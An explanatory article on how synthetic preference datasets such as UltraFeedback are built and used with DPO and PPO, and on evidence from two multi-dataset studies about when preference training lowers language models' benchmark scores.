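# When synthetic preference data makes a language model worse: the evidence, the causes and the filters

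## How preference data is made and how it trains a model

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model learns a great deal this way but answers questions erratically, since it may follow one question with another, as a web page might. Further rounds of training turn the model into an assistant, and the last of these usually uses preference data. This data consists of prompts with two answers each, one marked as better, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce answers like those marked as better.

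People once did nearly all of the work of choosing the better answer. In many public datasets, language models now write the answers, choose the better ones, or do both, because this is far cheaper than hiring people. Such synthetic preference data has made many open models better at conversation, but training on some public datasets lowers a model's scores. How that can happen depends on where the pairs of answers come from and how training uses them.

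### Imitation first, then comparison

After the raw predictor is trained, the next step is normally supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the model assigns the answer a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as large as possible on average over the dataset. To train InstructGPT at OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts for this step, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

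The demonstrations can also come from another model, in which case the student picks up the teacher's habits too. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. Their model got capitalization wrong and tended to preface its answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out the unwanted replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

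SFT only shows the model what to imitate. A preference pair adds a contrast by giving a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but they do not replace SFT. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped SFT and trained the raw predictor directly on preferences, the model learned nothing useful.

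Labels cover only the answers that somebody has labelled. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, which is typically a language model with its output layer replaced so that it produces a single number $r(x, y)$ for an answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

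Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, which depend only on the reward gap, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's.

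An LLM judge does a similar job to a reward model but needs no special training. It is a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4, prompted to rate an answer or pick the better of two. Developers use both judges and reward models to label data, throw out bad pairs and grade the finished model.

None of these sources of labels is very precise. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by people outside their training group. So a dataset is not unusual if a second judge thinks a fifth or a quarter of its labels are wrong, and the second judge may be the one who is mistaken.

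### Building a synthetic dataset

UltraFeedback is the standard example, and many later experiments train on it or on data derived from it. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) began by collecting 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. The prompts include conversations shared by users, instructions generated by models, and older language-processing tasks. They also include every question in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness that researchers commonly use to grade the trained models. A high TruthfulQA score means less if the model was trained on the questions, so it matters whether a given copy of the data still contains them.

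To generate the answers, Cui and colleagues assembled 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to weak ones such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, and drew four at random for each prompt. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. If one family's style always came with good answers, a model trained on the data could learn to produce the style rather than the quality. Including both strong and weak members of each family makes style a less reliable sign of quality. A property that predicts the label without making the answer better is called a spurious feature, and length and formatting are common examples. For more variety, they also gave each answering model a randomly drawn principle to follow, such as one about honesty. In total, they collected 255,864 answers.

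GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score, and had to give a reason. It saw all four answers to a prompt at once, which was meant to keep its ratings consistent. In a separate pass, GPT-4 saw one answer at a time, wrote a critique of it and gave it one overall score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and an otherwise identical one on the overall scores, then tested both on human comparisons from WebGPT, a dataset neither had trained on. The model trained on aspect scores predicted 65.2% of the human choices, against 62.0% for the other.

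The next step is to turn the ratings into pairs. Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. Suppose the four answers to a prompt average 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2. The first is chosen, and the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of the other three. They preferred this to always rejecting the worst answer because it gave more variety and made the training task harder. As a result, about one pair in three compares the best answer with the runner-up, where the judge's ranking is most likely to be arbitrary. This reduced version, UltraFeedback Binarized, has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

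The "chosen" answer is only the best of four in one judge's opinion. If all four models get a mathematics problem wrong, the chosen answer is wrong too.

### The DPO loss

The commonest way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. It needs no separate reward model. It starts from the gain of an answer, which is the change in its log-probability since training began:

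$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, ordinarily a frozen copy of the starting model. The gain is positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less so. Each pair then has a margin $m$, which is how much more the chosen answer has gained than the rejected one, multiplied by a number $\beta$:

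$$m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$$

The developer picks $\beta$, and 0.1, the value in *Zephyr*, is typical. Training minimizes the loss, an average over the $N$ pairs in the dataset, where $m_i$ is the margin of pair number $i$ and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i)$$

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so for any pair both gains and the margin are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of one pair's chosen answer by 4 and lowers that of its rejected answer by 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1.0$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(1.0) = 0.313$.

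Changes of 4 and 6 in log-probability are small when spread over a whole answer, even though they multiply one answer's probability by about 55 and divide the other's by about 400. The answers in UltraFeedback average 305 tokens, so a rise of 4 makes each token in an answer of that length about 1.3% more probable on average.

The margin depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2 while the rejected one's fell by 12, the loss would be the same, so the chosen answer can become less probable in a run that looks successful. The formula also makes each pair's effect on the parameters proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when the margin is 1, and 0.73 when the margin is −1. Pairs that the model still ranks against the label therefore have the most influence, whether or not the label is right.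 A larger $\beta$ lets a smaller change in probability produce the same margin, so it tends to keep the model closer to where it started.

The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), first trains a reward model on the pairs. The language model then generates new answers, and the reward model scores them. Training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. PPO therefore trains on the model's current answers, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

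Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from PPO's own objective. For any reward $r$, the model that best balances score against drift has a known form: it gives an answer the reference model's probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

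The constant $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss.

In the recipe from *Direct Preference Optimization*, the starting model writes both answers in each pair. Researchers call such pairs on-policy, because "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. Pairs with answers from other models are off-policy. Developers like to reuse public datasets, which are nearly always off-policy for the model they are training. Zephyr, for example, was trained on UltraFeedback, but its underlying model, Mistral-7B, is not among the 17 that answered the dataset's prompts. Rafailov and colleagues foresaw this mismatch and suggested first running SFT on the chosen answers when the model that wrote them is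 unavailable, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it, by bringing the reference model closer to the text it will have to rank.

### The tests

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, to judge whether a dataset helped or harmed a model. Ten benchmarks appear repeatedly in this literature.

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary to professional, and comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).
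- GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, put together.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and only an exact match with the final answer counts.
- ARC-Challenge contains grade-school science questions; Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, kept those that two simple word-matching algorithms both got wrong.
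- HellaSwag tests common sense through the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, with machine-generated wrong endings that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, selected to fool models.
- WinoGrande, from *WinoGrande* (2019), consists of sentences with a blank that one of two names in the sentence must fill, a task on which people score 94%.
- IFEval has around 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count; its source is Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*.
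- TruthfulQA, from *TruthfulQA* (2021), has 817 questions that invite a common false belief.
- HumanEval is a set of Python programming tasks, and its usual score, pass@1, is the share that a model solves in a single attempt.
- AlpacaEval has 805 mostly everyday requests, and its score is the percentage of cases in which an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's.

AlpacaEval differs from the other tests because its score is itself a preference. In *Zephyr* the judge was GPT-4, which had also labelled the training data, so a good result partly shows that the training transferred GPT-4's preferences. The Zephyr model won 90.6% of its comparisons, slightly more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. But on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also judged, it was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding. A developer who looked only at win rates could miss a loss of ability.

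### What "worse" means

People who write that a dataset made a model worse may have any of three things in mind.

People who say that preference data made a model worse may mean that the model scored lower on one benchmark than it did before training. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset containing only programming tasks. Its ARC-Challenge score fell from 54.95 to 45.05, but its HumanEval score rose from 57.93 to 70.68. Its average over all 14 benchmarks barely changed, from 50.09 to 50.16.

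Researchers who say that preference data made a model worse may mean that its average score over many benchmarks fell. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on votes from the 2024 edition of Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, and its average fell from 56.8 to 51.5. The votes came from people, so this result doesn't show whether synthetic labels make a model worse. Much of the fall came from safety, where the score dropped from 91.8 to 58.1, while instruction-following improved.

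"Worse" may also mean a smaller gain than another dataset gives. In the Llama experiments of Djuhera and colleagues, the dataset HelpSteer raised the average score from 50.09 to 50.44, while TuluDPO, a broad mixture, raised it to 53.96. HelpSteer is the weaker choice here, but training on it did not lower the model's average score.

A formula keeps these apart. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define forgetting as the average benchmark score before preference training minus the average after it:

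$$F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta), \qquad C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi)$$

where $c_k(\pi)$ is the score of model $\pi$ on benchmark $k$ and $K$ is the number of benchmarks. A positive $F$ means that the model has lost ability. For the Chatbot Arena votes $F$ is 5.3 points, for HelpSteer −0.35 and for Code-Preference-Pairs −0.07. With $K = 1$ and ARC-Challenge as the only benchmark, the figure for Code-Preference-Pairs becomes 9.9. A positive $F$, on one benchmark or on the average of many, is degradation proper; a smaller gain than a rival's is not. And since an average depends on which benchmarks go into it, a value near zero can conceal a large loss in one ability behind a gain in another.

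### The alignment tax

Papers on this subject often call the loss of capability an alignment tax and cite Ouyang and colleagues, who used the term more narrowly in March 2022. After PPO training on human preferences, their model InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3, the raw predictor it came from, on several public tests, namely the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. They called this a tax because it came from aligning the model, and a large loss would tempt people to use the more capable unaligned model. Their comparison with GPT-3 includes the effects of SFT as well as preference training, whereas most later studies use a baseline from a later stage of training.

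Mixing ordinary next-token training on the pretraining text into the PPO updates reduced the performance drops on every test and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, though DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. It lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD.

The phrase *alignment tax* is older than 2022. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used it for the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. They tested this with a long prompt describing a helpful assistant in place of preference training, and found that the prompt made small models worse at Python coding and their two largest better. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the expression to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano,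 an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, used the term for any cost of insisting on aligned systems. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly, for the general ability that a model loses during preference training, which their $F$ measures directly.

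## Public preference datasets compared side by side

The most direct way to test preference datasets is to train a separate copy of one model on each dataset, with the same settings, and run every copy on the same benchmarks. Two large studies have done this. In June 2024 Ivison and colleagues trained one model on fourteen datasets, and in November 2025 Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models on five. In both studies, the average score rarely fell, but large losses in a single ability were common. These losses did not depend simply on whether people or language models had picked the better answers.

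### Fourteen datasets, one model

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT, and ran DPO for three passes over each dataset. They grouped eleven benchmarks into six categories and averaged the category scores. MMLU measures factuality, and TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. The reasoning category includes GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles. Coding includes two sets of Python tasks, with ten attempts allowed at each task. Safety includes ToxiGen, which tests whether a model writes hateful text about social groups, and XSTest, which tests whether it refuses dangerous requests but still answers similar harmless ones. Instruction following includes IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval.

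For the two web datasets, readers of online forums voted on answers that other people had written. For six more, people judged answers, usually from language models. Ivison and colleagues class the other six as synthetic. Among these, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a later human-labelled dataset, describes the use of GPT-4 labels as a way to avoid the low quality of earlier human labels. UltraFeedback counts twice because Ivison and colleagues paired its answers once by GPT-4's overall score and once by the average of GPT-4's scores for separate aspects.

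Their results appear below. Factuality is missing because it stayed within a point of the starting model's 55.4 in every run.

| Dataset | Preferences from | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
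| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| 2023 Chatbot Arena | People | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| 2024 Chatbot Arena | People | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm (human) | People | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
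| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm (GPT-4) | Models | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | Models | 7,563 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Models | 12,859 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | Models | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
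| UltraFeedback (overall) | Models | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback (aspects) | Models | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Only three datasets lowered the average score, and people had labelled all three. The 2024 Chatbot Arena votes lowered it most, cutting safety by 33.7 points and coding by 7.4. The safety loss alone takes 5.6 points off the six-category average, which is more than the average fell overall. Without safety, the average rises slightly, from 49.8 to 50.2, because gains in instruction following and reasoning outweigh the loss in coding.

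Ivison and colleagues infer from the safety scores that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. A milder explanation is that people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous are unlikely to vote for a refusal. A model trained on their votes may then learn to refuse less, and it would do badly on XSTest even if it never wrote anything hateful. The published scores for these runs combine ToxiGen with XSTest, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

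Coding scores fell far more often than average scores did. Seven of the fourteen datasets lowered coding, including two synthetic ones, Nectar and AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 preferences. Nectar raised the average by 2.4 points but lowered coding by 1.9. Both web datasets lowered coding by about five points, even though one of them, StackExchange, comes from a network of question-and-answer sites best known for programming. Two other synthetic datasets, Capybara and Orca Pairs, raised coding slightly but lowered reasoning by a point or more.

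All six synthetic datasets raised the average score, but the choice of tests favoured them. GPT-4 labelled much of the synthetic data and is also the judge in AlpacaEval, which supplies two of the three instruction-following tests. The starting model averages 59.3 over the five categories other than instruction following. UltraFeedback raises that figure to 62.1 or 62.7, depending on the pairing, and Nectar raises it to 61.5. Orca Pairs and Capybara leave it almost unchanged, while AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 preferences lower it to 59.0. GPT-4 giving higher ratings to models trained on its own labels therefore does not fully explain UltraFeedback's advantage. Training on the test questions does not explain it either, since Ivison and colleagues used a copy of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions.

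The number of pairs poorly predicted the benefit. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, brought the average to 58.0, while SHP-2, with 500,000, brought it to 56.9. Across all fourteen runs, the rank correlation between the number of pairs and the final average is about 0.3, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few runs.

Within a single source, more data helped somewhat. When Ivison and colleagues cut three of the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each, the average fell from 57.8 to 56.7 for StackExchange, from 59.2 to 58.4 for Nectar and from 58.1 to 57.8 for HH-RLHF. Comparisons between sources also confound the amount of data with the amount of training, since three passes over SHP-2 train the model on 54 times as many pairs as three passes over HelpSteer.

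### The same pairs under PPO

A drop in score after DPO may not be due to the pairs alone. To check this, Ivison and colleagues also trained the same starting model with PPO on five of the datasets. For the larger datasets, they used the versions with 60,908 pairs, so some of the DPO scores differ from those above.

| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
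|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.8 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| 2023 Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback (aspects) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO gave a higher average score than DPO on every dataset. The mean difference was 0.7 points, which was statistically significant. DPO lowered coding scores below the starting model's on three of the five datasets, by as much as six points with Nectar, while PPO did so on none. Both methods used the same labels, so wrong labels alone cannot explain the coding losses. One possible cause is that DPO trains the model on text from other models or from people, whereas PPO trains it on its own answers. Ivison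 and colleagues also noticed that the PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems.

PPO only halved the safety loss from Chatbot Arena, leaving the model's safety score 12 points below where it started. A reward model trained on those votes evidently passes on some of the voters' preference for unsafe answers, whichever answers it scores. PPO also lowered truthfulness by an average of 2.5 points relative to DPO.

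### Five datasets, eight models

Fourteen runs from one starting model cannot show whether a dataset harms models in general. Djuhera and colleagues used fewer datasets and more models. They chose five sets that developers often use:

- TuluDPO has 272,898 pairs from several sources, including UltraFeedback.
- ORPO, which shares its name with a training method, has 44,218 pairs from open datasets.
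- UltraFeedback has pairs for a little over 60,000 prompts.
- HelpSteer is here the second edition, HelpSteer2, with human ratings of answers to 10,681 prompts.
- Code-Preference-Pairs has about 55,000 pairs, each with a working, commented program as the chosen answer and a copy with deliberately inserted bugs as the rejected one.

Djuhera and colleagues started with eight models. They first put two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, through SFT on the same data. The other six were public models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already put through SFT. For each model, the researchers used the same DPO settings for all five datasets.

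TuluDPO gave the highest average of the five datasets on all eight models. It is also the largest, but the other four do not rank by size. ORPO beat UltraFeedback on Llama and Qwen with about a quarter fewer pairs, and Code-Preference-Pairs came last on Llama despite being larger than ORPO. TuluDPO still made the Llama model worse at two tests, WinoGrande and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories).

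The Llama model trained on Code-Preference-Pairs gained an average of only 0.07 points across fourteen benchmarks because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It gained a total of 34.08 points on six benchmarks, including HumanEval, and lost a total of 33.08 on the other eight. Its score fell by almost ten points on ARC-Challenge, from 60.41 to 53.38 on HellaSwag, and from 76.40 to 69.93 on WinoGrande.

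The average also counts coding twice, because HumanEval+ consists of the HumanEval tasks with stricter checks. The average of the other twelve benchmarks falls by 1.6 points. Whether this dataset harmed the model, as measured by the fall in average score $F$, therefore depends on how many coding tests the average includes.

Comparing Llama with the other models shows which of these losses were specific to Llama. The table gives the change in score after training on Code-Preference-Pairs, calculated from the scores Djuhera and colleagues reported.

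| Starting model | Average of 14 | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.07 | +12.75 | −9.90 | −7.03 | −6.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.56 | +11.88 | +0.34 | +0.37 | −2.69 |
| Apertus 8B | +0.16 | +11.00 | −4.95 | −6.01 | −6.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +1.47 | +9.88 | −2.82 | +0.10 | −1.21 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.69 | +14.87 | −2.56 | −0.33 | −5.62 |
| Instella 3B | +0.19 | +7.72 | −1.36 | −0.21 | −5.36 |
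| SmolLM2 1.7B | −1.41 | +1.22 | −2.05 | −2.68 | −2.97 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +2.01 | +12.73 | +0.26 | +1.92 | −1.29 |

WinoGrande and MuSR scores fell for all eight models. Such consistent drops are hard to attribute to chance, even with fourteen benchmarks to search. Results on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are less consistent. Llama lost nearly ten points on ARC-Challenge while Qwen gained a fraction of a point, although the two had the same SFT data, the same DPO settings and nearly the same size. The dataset is clearly a risk to common-sense and reasoning scores, but the size of the loss depends on the model.

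Falls in the overall average were much rarer. The average ended below the starting model's in five of the 40 combinations of eight models and five datasets, all involving the two SmolLM models. Code-Preference-Pairs lowered SmolLM2's average by 1.41 points and SmolLM3's by 0.69. HelpSteer lowered them by 0.38 and 0.10. The fifth fall, of 0.92 points on SmolLM3, is listed under ORPO in Djuhera and colleagues' summary table but under UltraFeedback in their detailed results, so it is unclear which dataset caused it.

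With each of the three datasets that lowered SmolLM3's average, its MMLU score dropped from 54.24 to between 50.2 and 50.4, and its TruthfulQA score from 52.14 to between 49.2 and 49.8. One of those datasets contains only code, another contains conversations that people rated, and the third is a general collection. Such similar losses from such different data suggest that the model or its training settings had more to do with them than the content of any one dataset. HelpSteer did affect the model, even though the average fell by only 0.10. SmolLM3 lost about four points on both MMLU and IFEval, and gains in mathematics and coding almost cancelled out those losses.

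### An audit of the pairs

Djuhera and colleagues looked for causes by examining the datasets pair by pair. They had a large Llama model classify each prompt by task and rate its difficulty and clarity. They then scored both answers in each pair with FsfairX, a reward model, and checked whether the chosen answer received the higher score.

The reward model agreed with the preference label in only 70 to 80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It agreed more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation. HelpSteer was unusual in that the reward model gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores. It also had 35% of its prompts rated average or worse for clarity, while more than three quarters of the prompts in each of the other four datasets were rated good or excellent.

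A contradiction shows only that two judges disagree. Suppose the labels are right with probability $p$, the reward model is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the reward model agrees with 75% of the labels, the model could be perfect and a quarter of the labels wrong. It is also possible that every label is right and the model is wrong a quarter of the time, or that each is right about 85% of the time. In that last case, the label is correct in half of the pairs where the two disagree. When two answers are about equally good, there may be no correct label. GPT-4 gave both answers the same score in some UltraFeedback pairs, so the choice of preferred answer was arbitrary.

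FsfairX is also not fully independent of the data it scored, because its training set included UltraFeedback. It should therefore match UltraFeedback's labels more often than an outside judge would, but it still disagreed with at least a fifth of them. As a check, Djuhera and colleagues scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork, and found a similar spread of reward gaps, with more extreme values in both directions. Two reward models can make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with human judgments or verified answers.

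The audit is a poor predictor of which datasets do harm. TuluDPO had about as many contradictions as HelpSteer and gave the best results of the five datasets. Code-Preference-Pairs had the fewest contradictions but caused the largest losses.

Djuhera and colleagues also retrained Llama and Qwen on each dataset without the pairs whose labels the reward model's scores contradicted. The average benchmark score rose in all ten runs, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the removed pairs were less useful on the whole. But the Llama model trained on the reduced Code-Preference-Pairs still scored only 45.54 on ARC-Challenge and 53.46 on HellaSwag, almost as low as before. The cause of those losses was in the remaining pairs, whose labels agreed with the reward model's scores. The audit was more useful for building better data, and Djuhera and colleagues used it to create a filtered mixture, UltraMix.

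The number of pairs for each task also makes causes harder to identify. ORPO has a larger share of mathematics than TuluDPO, 29% against 17%, but TuluDPO is so much bigger that it contains about three and a half times as many mathematics pairs. That may explain why TuluDPO improved MATH scores more, though ORPO improved GSM8K scores more. Yet Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains no mathematics, also raised Llama's MATH score, from 12.08 to 15.11. Since MATH requires an exact match, some of these gains may come from neater formatting rather than better mathematics. Similarly, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge. The usual software scores ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and training on only commented code could disturb those probabilities without removing the underlying knowledge.

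### Limits of comparing whole datasets

A preference dataset combines prompts, answers and labels, so when one dataset does worse than another, the comparison does not show which of the three is responsible. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference data, therefore objects to the usual practice of treating a dataset as a single block. HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs differ in all three parts. The two versions of UltraFeedback come closer to a controlled comparison because they share the same prompts, pool of answers and judge. Changing only the score used to pair the answers raised the average from 60.3 to 61.0.

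Prompts alone can make a larger difference than that. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by prompt source and trained on each part separately, keeping the kind of answers and the judge the same. Prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 87.5, while prompts from FalseQA raised it slightly. The 811 pairs built on TruthfulQA's own questions did not improve truthfulness, which went from 56.6 to 55.7, though 811 pairs may have been too few to train on.

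The starting model also matters, and a result from one model may not hold for its successor. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO raised the Llama 2 model's reasoning score from 47.8 to 50.9. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reasoning fell from 58.6 to 56.2, although the overall average still rose by 2.8 points. Part of the reason may be that a model already better than the ones that wrote the training answers has less to learn from them, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

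Both studies used the same training settings for every dataset, which is necessary for a fair comparison but can favour some datasets. Ivison and colleagues tuned their settings on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and UltraFeedback came first. For Llama and Qwen, Djuhera and colleagues used the settings of the team that had built TuluDPO. A dataset that did badly might have done better with a lower learning rate or fewer passes. The best stopping point also varies between benchmarks. In a long PPO run by Ivison and colleagues, the IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass over the prompts and the GSM8K score peaked at the end of it, while the AlpacaEval score kept improving through three passes.

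Many of the differences are also small, and neither study gives error bars for its dataset scores. Two training runs on the same data will not give identical models, because of random factors such as the order of the pairs. For that reason, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select pairs for DPO, repeats its runs with several random seeds and reports the variance.

The tests also add noise. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so a score near 58 has a standard error of almost four points. Llama's gain of 12.75 points on HumanEval, or 21 more tasks solved, is too large to dismiss as noise, and so is the loss of nearly ten points on ARC-Challenge, which has over a thousand questions. But SmolLM2 doubled its HumanEval score, from 1.22 to 2.44, by solving just four tasks instead of two. SmolLM3's average fell by only 0.10 with HelpSteer, a change that could easily become a gain in a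 second run.

Two results from the same team show how much such details can change a finding. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), published five months before the five-dataset comparison, reports that DPO on Llama 3.1 8B with the Tülu preference mixture slightly lowered coding performance while raising the leaderboard averages. In the later paper, TuluDPO raised the same base model's HumanEval score from 57.93 to 67.24.

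### Human and synthetic labels

Whether a dataset was synthetic did not by itself predict harm in either study. In the 2024 comparison, the three datasets that lowered the average all had human labels, and the web datasets, in which people had both written and judged the answers, were among the worst for coding. In the 2025 comparison, HelpSteer, which people had labelled, accounted for two of the five falls in the average, and the fully synthetic Code-Preference-Pairs accounted for another two. Code-Preference-Pairs also caused the largest loss that Djuhera and colleagues recorded on ARC-Challenge, while UltraFeedback, also synthetic, improved the same Llama model's score on that test.

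These comparisons are between whole datasets, and most of the human-labelled ones still contain answers from language models. AlpacaFarm comes closest to comparing labellers alone, because it collected preferences from both people and GPT-4. The average score was 56.2 after training on the human preferences and 56.9 after training on the GPT-4 preferences, which had about twice as many pairs. Coding fell by 1.8 points with the human labels and 1.7 with GPT-4's, which suggests that the drop came more from something the two sets share, such as the kind of prompt or answer, than from who did the labelling.

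## Instruction datasets that lower a model's scores

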